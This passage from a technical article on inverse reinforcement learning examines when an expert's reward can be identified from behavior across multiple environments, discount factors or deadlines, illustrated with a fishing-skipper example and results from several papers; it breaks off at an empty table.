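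### Checking the condition with a matrix

The definition refers to every possible pair of functions w₁ and w₂, which nobody can check one by one. Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation on a matrix. For each action a, let T₁(a) be the table of next-state probabilities in the first environment, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let T₂(a) be the same table for the second environment, and let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each action contributes this block of rows:

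[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

Stacking the blocks for all the actions gives a matrix with one row for each equation and one column for each unknown value. In the equations, the second half of the columns has a minus sign, but this doesn't affect the matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

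The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a sum of multiples of the others. Each row in such a set removes one degree of freedom from the 2|S| unknown values. For calm weather and the current, the matrix has four rows, but one follows from the rest, so the rank is 3, which equals the required 2 × 2 − 1.

The rank is at most 2|S| − 1, because adding a constant to every reward never changes the agent's behavior. At that maximum, the behavior determines the reward up to a constant. Each drop of one below the maximum adds one independent way to change the reward without changing the behavior.

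Cao and colleagues stated their condition as sufficient, and Rolland and colleagues show that the rank condition is equivalent to it and also necessary. If the rank is too low, some reward that differs from the true one by more than a constant fits both experts' behavior perfectly. The matrix depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so an observer who knows these can compute the rank before collecting any behavior.

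The three-state example from the previous section shows how the test can fail. The agent chooses left or right in S, ends up in A or B, and stays there. Observing it before and after the destinations swap gives six equations in six unknowns, but their rank is 4 and the test requires 5. The second record rules out the shaped table, but it doesn't rule out an extra reward of any size added to both actions in S. In both environments the agent leaves S after one step and never returns, so this extra reward affects none of its choices. It would matter in an environment where the agent could stay in S. An extra reward of 1 per step would make staying there forever worth 10, although going left at once is better under the true reward.

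### Three experts

With three experts, the observer can equate the formula for expert 1 with those for experts 2 and 3. This gives 3|S| unknown values and twice as many equations as with two experts. Corollary 4 of Rolland and colleagues shows that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of this larger system has rank 3|S| − 1. The same construction extends to any number of experts.

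A third expert can make it possible to identify the reward when no two experts are enough. In the three-state example, suppose we add an environment in which left leads to A, as it did originally, but right keeps the agent in S. The agent's behavior then reveals any extra reward for being in S.

However, the original environment and this new one are not enough by themselves. Suppose γ = 0.9, and we add 1 to the reward for going left in S and 0.1 to the rewards for going right in S and for each step in B. In the original environment, going right gains 0.1 at once and 0.1 on every later step in B, for a discounted total of 1. In the new environment, going right gains 0.1 and returns the agent to S, where it faces the same choice and can again gain a total of 1. That is worth 0.9 after discounting, which brings the gain from going right to 1. Both actions therefore gain 1 in each environment,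 so the change does not affect the agent's recorded behavior in either.

After the swap, left leads to B and gains 1.9, while right leads to A and gains 0.1, so we can detect the change in the swapped environment. Pairing the swapped and new environments also leaves one change undetected, but it has a different form. Each of the three pairs gives a rank of 4, but 5 is required. All three environments together give the required rank of 8.

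### Changing only the discount factor

The observer may also watch two experts who act in the same environment but differ in patience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from intensive care, where some teams take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. The paper interprets the aggressive practice as reflecting a smaller discount factor, because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's condition.

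Shaping generally leaves behavior unchanged only at the discount factor it was built for. Skalse and Abate showed that a reward inferred under one discount factor can therefore fail under another. Here the mismatch helps the observer, who can detect the shaping from the second expert's behavior.

In calm weather, a skipper with γ = 0.5 sails from the harbor on 39% of days and leaves the reef on 7%. With z for her difference in value between reef and harbor, her behavior gives a new line of candidates, which we can compare with the one for γ = 0.9:

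| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r(harbor, sail) | 0.35 − 0.9x | −0.43 − 0.5z |
| r(reef, stay) | 0.85 + 0.1x | 0.43 + 0.5z |
| r(reef, sail) | −2.50 + x | −2.14 + z |

Equating the rows gives x = 1.50 and z = 1.14, and both columns then contain the true rewards. Any two different discount factors, however close, would have worked for this environment.

In general, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant from two different discount factors if and only if a particular matrix has rank |S| − 1 (Rolland and colleagues, Corollary 5). The matrix is formed by choosing one action a₁, subtracting each of the other actions' tables of next-state probabilities in turn from the table for a₁, and stacking the results.

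The condition means that the agent must have some influence over every quantity that varies with the state. Suppose we give each state a number q(s), where q is not constant. If the average of q tomorrow is the same for every action in every state, the agent cannot influence q and the condition fails. For the skipper no such quantity exists, since she can affect any difference between harbor and reef by sailing. In the three-state example, let q be 1 in S and 0 elsewhere. Tomorrow's average is zero whatever the agent does, so two discount factors do not settle the reward there either. The weather, if it is part of the state, is another quantity the agent cannot influence.

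The proof is short. With the same dynamics for both experts, the equation for w₁ and w₂ becomes

w₁(s) − w₂(s) = Σ T(s′|s,a) [γ₁w₁(s′) − γ₂w₂(s′)]

The left side does not depend on the action, so the right side cannot either. The agent's actions therefore do not affect the average of the quantity in brackets, and under the condition that quantity must equal some constant c everywhere. The right side is then an average of c, so w₁ − w₂ also equals c. Solving the two relations gives w₁ = c(1 − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂), which is a constant, as required.

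The same condition determines whether combining a first environment with one like the tug's, where actions do not affect the next state, is enough. The second environment reveals how the immediate rewards of different actions differ within each state. To compare rewards across states, the observer also needs a first environment in which the agent has enough influence over the next state. Rolland and colleagues note that the condition also appears in a result about a single expert whose reward depends only on the state.

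### A case with infinitely many states

Cao and colleagues prove a stronger result for what control engineers call linear-quadratic problems, which go back to Kalman's original question. The state and the action are both numbers. The state might be how far a room is from its target temperature, and the action how much to heat or cool it. The next state is

s′ = μ̄ + μₛs + μₐa + noise

where the noise has a normal distribution and its size may also depend linearly on the state and action. The reward is a quadratic function of s and a, so it can penalize both discomfort and the use of energy. An entropy-regularized expert then chooses its action from a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the state.

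If the reward is quadratic, the unknown value function is also quadratic, v(s) = β₂s² + β₁s + β₀, whereas for an arbitrary reward it could be an arbitrary function of s. Since β₀ affects only the reward's constant term, observing one expert leaves two degrees of freedom besides that constant, β₂ and β₁.

In the simplest room, s′ = s + a plus noise of fixed size. Changing β₂ moves the reward's coefficients for s², sa and a² along the direction (γ − 1, 2γ, γ), which is (−0.1, 1.8, 0.9) at γ = 0.9 and (−0.5, 1, 0.5) at γ = 0.5. Each expert's behavior confines the three coefficients to a line. Lines in different directions can cross only once, and the crossing fixes β₂ for both experts. Changing β₁ moves the coefficients for s and a along (γ − 1, γ), which also differs between the two discount factors, so a second crossing fixes the rest. If the dynamics differ as well, the observer makes the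 same comparison using each expert's own directions.

Cao and colleagues conclude that in this setting two different discount factors always identify the reward up to a constant. Their own calculation, however, implies that this holds only if the action shifts the average next state. In general, the direction for β₁ is (γμₛ − 1, γμₐ), so two discount factors give different directions only if μₐ is not zero. (The paper prints a plus sign in the first part, but its derivation gives a minus, and the conclusion is the same with either sign.) If heating changed only how erratic the temperature was, the agent could not influence tomorrow's average temperature, and the reward for a warmer or colder room would stay partly unknown.

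The observer must also be right that the reward is quadratic. That assumption reduces the ambiguity from a whole curve to two numbers before the observer considers the second expert.

### What the observer has to know

All these results assume that the two experts have the same reward and that it depends only on the state and action. If the reward also depends on the next state, the two formulas from Theorem 1 may describe different averages, as with the skipper's rewards of 8 and −2 for successful and failed crossings. This problem doesn't arise when the experts have different discount factors but the same dynamics, because the average is then the same for both. The observer recovers that average reward, which is enough to predict behavior under a third discount factor but not in different weather.

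The observer can partly test whether the experts share a reward. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 equations, of which at most 19 are independent. The observed policies must therefore satisfy at least 31 further relations for a common reward to exist. If they don't, at least one assumption is false. Theorem 2 covers this case, in which no reward is consistent with both experts.

But passing the test does not prove that the assumptions are true. Yao and colleagues point out that in most applications nobody knows the experts' discount factors in advance, and they study what happens to the standard entropy-based method when the observer assumes the wrong ones. Either no reward reproduces the experts' policies, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true reward.

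The skippers with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 show how the error can go unnoticed. If the observer believes that the less patient skipper has γ = 0.6, the equations still have exactly one solution, with a cost of 1.34 for the outbound trip and 0.62 for the trip home, when both are actually 1. This solution reproduces both policies perfectly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the data. More experts may help. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues found that with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any reward.

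The agent may also not have a single discount factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that the work of Cao and colleagues, like other studies of the question, assumes exponential discounting, in which every step of delay multiplies a reward by the same γ. If a person discounts hyperbolically, steeply over the next few days and more gently after that, the observer has no single γ to put into the equations.

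If both experts have the same unknown weight λ, the observer loses only the scale of the reward, as with a single expert. If their weights differ, the observer has to know at least the ratio of the weights. Otherwise, the observer could mistake a difference in the experts' randomness for a difference in what they value.

Rolland and colleagues show that the rank condition stays the same if the bonus for randomness is another smooth, strongly convex function of the policy instead of entropy, because the change affects only the known side of the equations. The observer still has to know that function. The result does not extend to a strictly optimal expert, or to one who usually takes the best action but occasionally chooses at random.

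The observer must also know each expert's action probabilities in every state and the transition dynamics of both environments, which determine the matrix. Rolland and colleagues suggest that the two experts could be one person whose environment changes over time, if she adapts to the change and her reward stays the same. But the formula describes someone who acts as though the current dynamics will last forever. A skipper who knows in winter that spring is coming will value being in position at the reef more than the winter dynamics alone would justify. The season is then part of her state, so the observer has records from only one environment.

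The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes that the observer knows the policies exactly. It does not measure how different the two environments are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-state example that meets the condition even though the true reward with its sign reversed explains both experts almost perfectly.

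## What more environments cannot settle, and when that does not matter

A record from another expert helps only if she would act differently under some false reward that fits all the earlier records. Some false rewards fit the records from every environment. The simplest are wrong only about things the agent cannot influence in any of them.

### Rewards for what the agent cannot influence

Suppose the skipper's state includes the weather as well as her location. There are four states: harbor or reef, in calm or storm. Every crossing succeeds on a calm day, and one in ten succeeds in a storm. A storm follows a calm day with probability 0.2 and a stormy day with probability 0.5, wherever the boat is and whatever she does. The weather is an exogenous variable because its next value depends only on its current value. It can still affect the rest of the state, as storms do here by blocking most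 crossings.

Now suppose she dislikes storms, and every stormy day lowers her reward by 3, whether she is in the harbor or at the reef. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total of these reductions is 7.40 starting from a calm day and 11.51 from a stormy one, whatever she does. In any given state, her dislike lowers the values of both actions equally, so she sails exactly as often as a skipper who doesn't mind storms or one who enjoys them.

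Watching her elsewhere doesn't help. On a stormier coast, in a strong current or with a different discount factor, the two totals may differ, but they still depend only on how the weather develops by itself. Rolland and colleagues conclude (Corollary 6) that if the state contains an exogenous variable, an observer cannot identify the reward, even up to a constant, from any number of experts, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment. Their proof shows that the observer can add a separate constant to the reward for each value of the variable. If the weather has m possible values, the rank of the experts' matrix is therefore at least m − 1 below what identification requires.

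Exogenous variables are common in practice. Rolland and colleagues mention customer demand in inventory problems, weather in wildfire management, and stock market movements. Their simulations include wind on a grid and a firm's productivity.

The unknown constants start to matter when the agent can influence the variable. Suppose the reef in a new environment lies behind a headland, where it is always calm. Being there on a calm day now saves the skipper 7.40 in future storm penalties, compared with staying in the harbor for good. An observer who has seen her only where both places had the same weather cannot tell how hard she will try to get there. A record of her behavior in this new environment would identify the constants, because the weather she meets there depends on where she goes and is no longer exogenous.

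### Rewards that depend on the next state

The identification theorems for two experts assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it may also depend on the next state, potential shaping creates a further ambiguity, even without exogenous variables. Shaping leaves behavior unchanged under any transition dynamics, so adding environments cannot remove this ambiguity when the experts share a discount factor. This leaves one free number per state, the value of the potential there. Changing all these values by the same amount shifts the reward by the usual constant.

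The other ambiguity in such rewards, S′-redistribution, does disappear with enough environments. This example again leaves out the weather and uses three records of the skipper at γ = 0.9. One comes from calm weather, one from the current that carries a drifting boat across, and one from a mooring so firm that neither action moves the boat. The reward now consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of two locations, two actions and two next locations. Each record supplies two independent action frequencies, six in total, and shaping accounts for the remaining two numbers.

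Shaping is the only ambiguity that remains. If a change to the reward cannot be detected from any of the three records, it must act like shaping within each one, though perhaps with a different potential each time. An action that leaves the boat in place changes the reward by −(1 − γ)Φ(s), which determines Φ for that record. Keeping the engine off leaves the boat in place both in calm weather and at the mooring, so those two records must have the same potential. Running the engine leaves it in place both at the mooring and in the current, so all three potentials must be the same. Since the records together include every possible move, the whole change is shaping with that potential. The same argument works with more locations but needs more environments.

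The ambiguity that remains can be large. If γ = 0.9 and Φ is 10 at the reef and 0 in the harbor, the shaped reward describes a skipper who gets nothing from a day's fishing, gains 9 whenever she arrives at the reef and loses 10 whenever she leaves it. Fuel still costs her 1. Nobody could distinguish her from the original skipper by her behavior in any weather or current.

A second discount factor distinguishes the two skippers. At γ = 0.5, the skipper who sails for the bonus leaves the harbor on 98% of calm days, while the original skipper leaves on 39%. In general, adding one expert with a different γ is enough to rule out shaping if the agent in that expert's environment has some influence over every quantity that varies with the state. This is the same condition as for identifying a state-action reward from two discount factors.

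A second discount factor does nothing about S′-redistribution, however, which only a change of dynamics can expose. The table assumes that the agent's influence is sufficient in this sense, which also excludes exogenous variables:

| Records | Unknown, apart from a constant | Prediction under new dynamics | Prediction under a new γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough different dynamics, one γ | Shaping | Correct | Can fail |
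| One set of dynamics, two values of γ | S′-redistribution | Can fail | Correct |
| Enough different dynamics, and a second γ in one of them | Nothing | Correct | Correct |

Replacing the entropy-regularized agent with another model of behavior is unlikely to remove these limits. Skalse and Abate argue that most plausible models with exponential discounting will have both ambiguities.

### Predicting behavior without identifying the reward

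In two of the table's rows, the observer can make some correct predictions without knowing the reward. Rolland and colleagues worked out when this is possible for rewards on states and actions. They say that two environments, each with its discount factor, "generalize" to a third if every reward that fits the experts in the first two gives the optimal policy in the third. They prove in Theorem 11 that this happens exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would not narrow the feasible reward set further.

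The test compares two matrices from the rank condition for identification. Let M₁₂ be the matrix for the two observed experts and M₁₂₃ the larger matrix that also includes an expert in the third environment. The first two environments generalize to the third if and only if

rank(M₁₂) = rank(M₁₂₃) − |S|

The equation holds when the same number of values remain free with two experts as with three. With two experts there are 2|S| unknown values, of which 2|S| − rank(M₁₂) remain free. With three experts, 3|S| − rank(M₁₂₃) remain free.

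If they are equal, a third expert's behavior would rule out no candidate rewards. Every candidate fits what that expert would do, so the observer can plan with any of them and get the right policy. If the third expert's behavior would rule out a candidate, planning with that candidate would give the wrong policy in the third environment. Like the test for identification, this test requires no behavior from the third environment.

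Suppose the observer has watched the skipper with changing weather at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.5 in the same environment. With four states, identification requires rank 7, but M₁₂ has rank 6 because the observer still doesn't know how much a stormy day lowers her reward. If the third environment has a different pattern of storms, different chances of crossing or another discount factor, M₁₂₃ has rank 10. Since 10 − 4 = 6, the rank of M₁₂, the prediction will be correct. If the third environment has the sheltered reef, M₁₂₃ has rank 11, and the test fails because 11 − 4 = 7, not 6.

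Rolland and colleagues offer the intuition that the third environment should not vary too much from the observed ones. In this example, the size of the change is a poor guide. The observer can predict what the skipper would do on a coast with storms on nine days out of ten. But the test fails even for a reef with slightly fewer storms than the harbor, because her choice of location then affects how many storms she meets. The prediction error would be small if she disliked storms only slightly, but the observer has no evidence of how much she dislikes them.

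Generalization can also work in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two gridworlds (small environments where an agent moves between cells) that share reward features but have different layouts. Teaching in the first gridworld rules out every reward that teaching in the second does, plus some others. A reward learned in the first therefore works in both, while one learned in the second can fail in the first.

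Theorem 11 gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) derives a graded version for experts who act for a fixed number of steps and whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, it compares how sensitive the optimal policy is to each possible change in the reward with how much the demonstrations so far have revealed about that change. The resulting number is large if the policy depends on parts of the reward that the demonstrations revealed little about.

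Once the observer has enough initial data, the loss from using the inferred reward in an environment is, with high probability, at most this number times a measure of the estimation error. The bound applies to the environments in which the observer can request demonstrations. For other environments, Villin and colleagues must allow for an extra error that more demonstrations do not reduce.

### Predicting behavior under a new discount factor

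Suppose an observer has records of an agent's behavior under two discount factors in one environment and wants to predict its behavior under a third. This is easy if the two records identify the reward. Corollary 12 of Rolland and colleagues also covers cases in which they do not. If some action a₀ commutes with every other action, records from any two different discount factors above zero are enough to predict behavior under any third. An action a₀ commutes with a if taking a₀ and then a gives the same probabilities for the agent's final state as taking a and then a₀, or T(a₀)T(a) = T(a)T(a₀).

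An action that leaves the state exactly as it is always commutes with the others, and for such an action the proof is short. As before, a change to the reward that neither expert's behavior reveals corresponds to two functions w₁ and w₂ with

w₁ − γ₁T(a)w₁ = w₂ − γ₂T(a)w₂ for every action a

For the action that changes nothing, T(a)w₁ is w₁, and the equation becomes (1 − γ₁)w₁ = (1 − γ₂)w₂. Using this to eliminate w₂ from the equation for any other action gives T(a)w₁ = w₁. So the expected value of w₁ at the next step equals its current value, whatever the agent does. The hidden change to the reward is (1 − γ₁)w₁, which rewards the agent for something it cannot shift even on average, like the color of a boat that nobody can repaint, so it cannot affect behavior under any discount factor.

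Rolland and colleagues show with a counterexample that the commuting condition cannot simply be dropped. The counterexample has three states and two actions. Under either action, the chance of being in the third state tomorrow is 30% from the first state, 20% from the second and 50% from the third. But the actions lead to the first and second states with different probabilities, so they affect the chance of being in the third state the day after tomorrow. From the first state, that chance is 34% under one action and 32% under the other.

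Because of this delay, a reward change can leave behavior the same at both observed discount factors but alter it at any other, much as a quadratic can be zero at two chosen points and nowhere else. M₁₂ has rank 4, while rank(M₁₂₃) − |S| is 5. A third discount factor would also determine the reward in this case, because M₁₂₃ has rank 8, the rank required for identification.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In changing weather, the skipper's two actions do not commute. If she sails from the harbor on a calm day and stays the next day, she will certainly be at the reef, but if she stays first and then sails, a storm may stop her. Her behavior under two discount factors still generalizes to any third, because the only unknown is how much the weather lowers her reward.

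### When the remaining rewards disagree

If an environment fails the test, the observer may still need to choose a policy for it. Many methods pick one reward that fits the demonstrations and plan with it. A cautious observer could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. But as Lazzati and Metelli point out, this loss is infinite for every policy unless the observer limits the size of the rewards, and even then the best policy is generally hard to compute. They propose minimizing the average loss instead.

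This turns out to be simple. The loss of a policy π under a reward r is the best achievable value under r minus the value of π:

loss(π, r) = max V(r) − V^π(r)

The first term does not depend on the observer's choice of policy. The second is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often and how soon π collects it, so its average over many reward functions is the value of π under the average reward function. The observer can therefore minimize the average loss by planning with the average of the feasible reward functions, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. This also holds when the new environment has constraints, such as a limit on fuel.

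For an entropy-regularized expert, the centroid follows from Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, which gives one feasible reward for each choice of v. Lazzati and Metelli let v(s) range over the same interval around zero in every state and weight every choice equally. The terms in v then average to zero, and the centroid is λ log π(a|s). For a strictly optimal expert, their centroid assigns 1 to the observed action in each visited state and 0 to every other action there. An observer can estimate either centroid from demonstrations alone, without knowing the transition dynamics.

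These are the same rewards that merely restate the expert's policy, and using them can lead to mistakes. In winter, an agent that plans with the skipper's centroid and no entropy bonus tries to sail every day, although under her true reward it would do better to stay in the harbor. It loses 0.53 in discounted reward, which is small compared with the 10 that being at the reef is worth.

Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already discussed the reward log π(a|s) and shown that it can lead to errors in new environments. They defend it by arguing that it minimizes the average error when the observer has no other information. In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, they reversed the arrow actions, so that the action for left moved the agent right. The centroid policies repeated the expert's actions as far as possible. This would be right for an expert who cared about the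 actions themselves, but not for one who wanted to reach a particular cell. The simulations compared the centroid policies with one that mimics the expert's record, so they do not show how well the centroid performs under a known true reward.

The average also depends on which rewards the observer includes and how it weights them. A common choice gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favors some policies before the observer has seen any behavior, because those policies are optimal for more of the rewards. They instead limit the size of the value function and of the differences between action values, which gives every policy the same weight in the observed environment. They note that policies may not have equal weight in the new environment.

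They use this distribution only to weigh the candidates, and do not claim that experts' rewards really follow it. But it treats every state as equally likely to be good or bad, so the average expert under it has no long-term goals.

Even rough knowledge about the reward can change the answer. Suppose the observer knows that fuel costs the skipper between 0 and 3 per crossing, and gives equal weight to every cost in that range. We again set the reward for staying in the harbor to 0. The average of the rewards that fit her calm-weather behavior has a fuel cost of 1.5 and assigns 1.06 to a day's fishing. Both numbers are too high, but planning with this reward still leads to the correct decision in winter, which is to keep the boat in the harbor.

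Another way to choose among the remaining rewards is to fix a normalization. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require the average reward in each state, under some reference policy, to equal a number chosen in advance. Exactly one reward then fits the expert's behavior, and the observer can use it in the new environment. Economists often normalize by setting the reward for one action to zero in every state.

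If we do this for the skipper's action of staying, the reward that fits her calm-weather behavior is 8 for sailing out, 0 for fishing and −11 for sailing home. In winter it gives 8 for every attempt to leave the harbor, so the observer predicts that she sails every day. Hao and colleagues prove bounds on the error in estimating the policy that the normalized reward implies in the new environment. That policy would be right for the skipper if a day spent at the reef were worth no more to her than a day spent in the harbor, but she values the day at the reef more because she can fish there.

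## Assumptions that identify a reward from a single environment

If a day at the reef had been worth no more to the skipper than a day in the harbor, setting the reward for staying to zero would have recovered her true reward from calm weather alone. Other assumptions about the reward can also make one environment enough when they are true, but a false assumption may leave the observer with a wrong reward that fits the record perfectly. Researchers have proved identification theorems for rewards that depend only on the state, rewards that stay constant until a known deadline, and rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

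### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose fuel is free, and the skipper earns 1 for every day that begins at the reef and 0 for every day that begins in the harbor, whatever she does with the boat. Theorem 1 must then give the same reward for every action in a state. Writing out its formula for two actions a and b and subtracting gives

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ [Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − Σ T(s′|s,b) v(s′)]

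These equations no longer contain the reward. When the reward depends only on the state, the agent can prefer one action to another only because of where each action leads, so its preferences reveal the value function. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits a policy if and only if some v solves these equations (Theorem 5).

In calm weather with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this skipper chooses the action that leads to the reef on 71% of days, wherever she starts. The log-odds of this choice are 0.9 and must equal 0.9x, where x is again the value of the reef minus the value of the harbor. So x is 1, and Theorem 1 correctly gives a reward that is 1 higher at the reef than in the harbor.

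With n states and k actions there are n × (k − 1) equations for n unknown values, so the observer can partly test the assumption. It fails for the original skipper, who pays for fuel, because her log-odds of 0.35 for sailing from the harbor would require x = 0.39, while her log-odds of 3.35 for staying at the reef would require x = 3.72.

For such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest taking the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. For the skipper this gives x = 2.06, with costs of 1.50 for the trip out and 0.44 for the trip home, and a reward of 1.06 for a day's fishing. The observer would then predict that she sails out on 30% of winter days, but the correct figure is 37%.

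Passing the test does not prove the assumption. Suppose a skipper cares nothing for the reef but gets a reward of 0.9 from following a routine of sailing when she is in the harbor and staying when she is at the reef. She also follows this routine on 71% of days, so the observer concludes that she values the reef. In the current that carries a drifting boat across, the observer expects her to run the engine on 29% of harbor days, but she runs it on 71%.

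### How much influence the agent needs

Even if the true reward depends only on the state, it is not identifiable in every environment. Fu and colleagues proposed a condition on the dynamics called decomposability. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from a single state, which may be one of the two, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other.

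Their Theorem 5.1 says that under this condition, if the true reward is state-only and the observer finds a state-only reward that produces the expert's policy, the inferred reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. To see why, take two state-only rewards r and r′ that give the same policy. For some function f of the state,

r′(s) − r(s) = γ Σ T(s′|s,a) f(s′) − f(s) for every action a

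The left side does not depend on the action, so all actions in s must lead to the same average of f. If each action has only one possible outcome, f must have the same value at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. The links extend this equality to all states, so f is constant and r′ differs from r only by a constant.

With random transitions, however, actions can lead to equal averages even when f is not constant. For example, when a tug moves the skipper's boat by coin toss, she can reach either the harbor or the reef from either place, so the two are linked. But if fuel is free, she has no reason to prefer one action to the other, and she behaves the same way whatever the reef is worth to her. Cao and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has only one action. They add that Fu and colleagues do not state the role of actions precisely, and that the condition Fu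 and colleagues give is not sufficient on some readings.

Rolland and colleagues point out that the corrected condition is the same as the condition for identifying a state-action reward from two discount factors in one environment. If some state-only reward fits the policy, the observer can identify it up to a constant if and only if the agent has some influence over the expected value, at the next step, of every quantity that varies with the state (Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues).

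Whenever the state-only assumption is enough to identify the reward, a record from a second expert with a different discount factor would make the assumption unnecessary. The assumption does not help identify how the reward depends on exogenous variables such as the weather, because the agent cannot influence them.

Cao and colleagues identify two cases in Corollary 4 where decomposability is the right condition. Either each action has only one possible outcome, or each state offers as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as there are possible next states.

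For an environment that fails it, suppose the skipper can fish at a north reef or a south reef but has to return to the harbor after each day's fishing. The reefs are linked, since she can reach both from the harbor, but the harbor is linked to neither. Her choices show which reef she prefers but not how either compares with the harbor. With γ = 0.9, the observer can add 9 to the reward for a day in the harbor and subtract 10 from the reward for a day at either reef. These changes cancel, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so they don't affect her choices here. If a new environment lets her stay in the harbor, an observer using this false reward will predict that she hardly ever leaves.

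Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call decomposability overly idealized and propose another condition. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's policy to get a single matrix P, and require P − I to have rank |S| − 1. They argue that large random environments almost always meet this condition. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes the same condition and calls it highly feasible in practice.

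But averaging over the policy discards the differences between actions, which carry all the information about a state-only reward. The skipper with the tug and the skipper with two reefs both meet the rank condition, yet neither skipper's behavior identifies her reward. The condition is easy to satisfy because it holds whenever the expert can eventually reach any state from any other.

### Rewards that work under all dynamics

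Fu and colleagues also state a converse, Theorem 5.2, for rewards that may depend on the action and the next state. They claim that if the true reward is state-only, then any reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must also be state-only.

Potential shaping shows that the converse is false as stated. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a state-only reward r(s) preserves the optimal policy under every transition dynamics, by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, but the new reward depends on the next state unless Φ is constant.

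The proof in the paper's appendix uses one example with γ = 1. An agent in state S takes action a to reach A or action b to reach B, and then returns to S. The reward is 1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. The proof moves these rewards one step earlier, to actions a and b in S, which leaves the best policy unchanged. It then swaps the destinations, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. An agent that optimizes the moved rewards still takes action a and reaches B, where the true reward is −1.

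As in the earlier three-state example, the failure occurs because the table encodes the old dynamics. A reward of 1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B would still produce the right behavior after the swap.

The converse does hold for rewards on states and actions. Under dynamics like the tug's, where actions don't affect the next state, an entropy-regularized agent with a state-only reward chooses all actions equally often. A reward that depended on the action would make the agent favor some actions over others, so it cannot be disentangled with respect to all dynamics. For rewards that may also depend on the next state, records under enough different dynamics leave only shaping undetermined, so a disentangled reward must equal the true state-only reward up to a constant and potential shaping. If the discount factor may also change, the shaped rewards are not disentangled either,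 and the original conclusion holds.

None of this is a reason to believe that an expert's reward is state-only. The original skipper's reward includes the cost of fuel, and it gives the right policy under all dynamics because it is her true reward. An observer who assumes a state-only reward, hoping for better transfer, cannot represent that cost.

### A constant reward and a deadline

A deadline can greatly help the observer identify a reward that stays the same over time, because the agent's policy still changes as time runs out. It does not help if the reward can change at every step.

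Suppose the original skipper's season ends on a known date and she doesn't care what happens afterwards. On the last day, only the immediate reward counts, so she makes the same choices as when the tug moves the boat overnight. Her log-odds for sailing from the harbor are −1, the cost of the fuel.

One day earlier, she sails from the harbor with probability 43%, or log-odds of −0.27. This is 0.73 higher than on the last day, and the increase is the discounted advantage of starting the last day at the reef. Dividing by the discount factor of 0.9 gives an advantage of 0.81. The observer already knows how her last-day choices depend on the rewards within each place, so the observer can convert this advantage into the difference in reward between a day at the reef and a day in the harbor, which is 1.

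Changing the number of days left therefore has the same effect as adding a second environment. The dynamics and the reward stay the same, but the weight of the future relative to today changes. More generally, with a deadline after n steps, the leftover term from potential shaping, γⁿΦ(sₙ), no longer shrinks to zero, so the shaping can be detected from the agent's behavior if the agent can influence the potential of its final state.

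*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when a single environment is enough to identify the reward of an entropy-regularized agent, if the environment is deterministic. With λ = 1, the probability of a whole path of states and actions from a given starting state is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The logarithm of the ratio of two such paths' probabilities is therefore the difference between their total rewards. Each path gives one linear equation in the rewards for single steps, with coefficients equal to the number of times each state-action pair occurs on the path. The observer needs enough independent equations to recover the single-step rewards from the totals.

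Suppose the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other. Kim and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon then identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A cycle is a route that ends where it began. The skipper with two reefs does not meet this condition because all her cycles have even length. If she starts in the harbor, the number of days left determines whether she ends in the harbor or at a reef, so the deadline does not rule out the false reward with 9 and −10.

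An environment passes the test if the agent can stay put in just one state, because this creates a cycle of length 1. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze, and advise designing the maze so that the mouse can stay still.

They leave random transitions as an open question, but show by example that randomness can make the reward impossible to identify. In their example, which is like the tug's, every action leads to every state with equal probability.

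Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions and to agents that also receive a known final reward. The policy at the last step gives the differences between the rewards of actions within each state, which leaves one unknown number per state. Each possible sequence of actions then gives a linear equation in these unknowns, where each state's coefficient is the expected discounted number of visits to that state. The observer can identify the reward if there are as many linearly independent equations as states, and if the agent could be in any state at the last step.

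Their example has three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B. The cycles have lengths 2 and 3, which have no common divisor greater than 1. With γ = 1, these three paths of seven steps starting from A are enough:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
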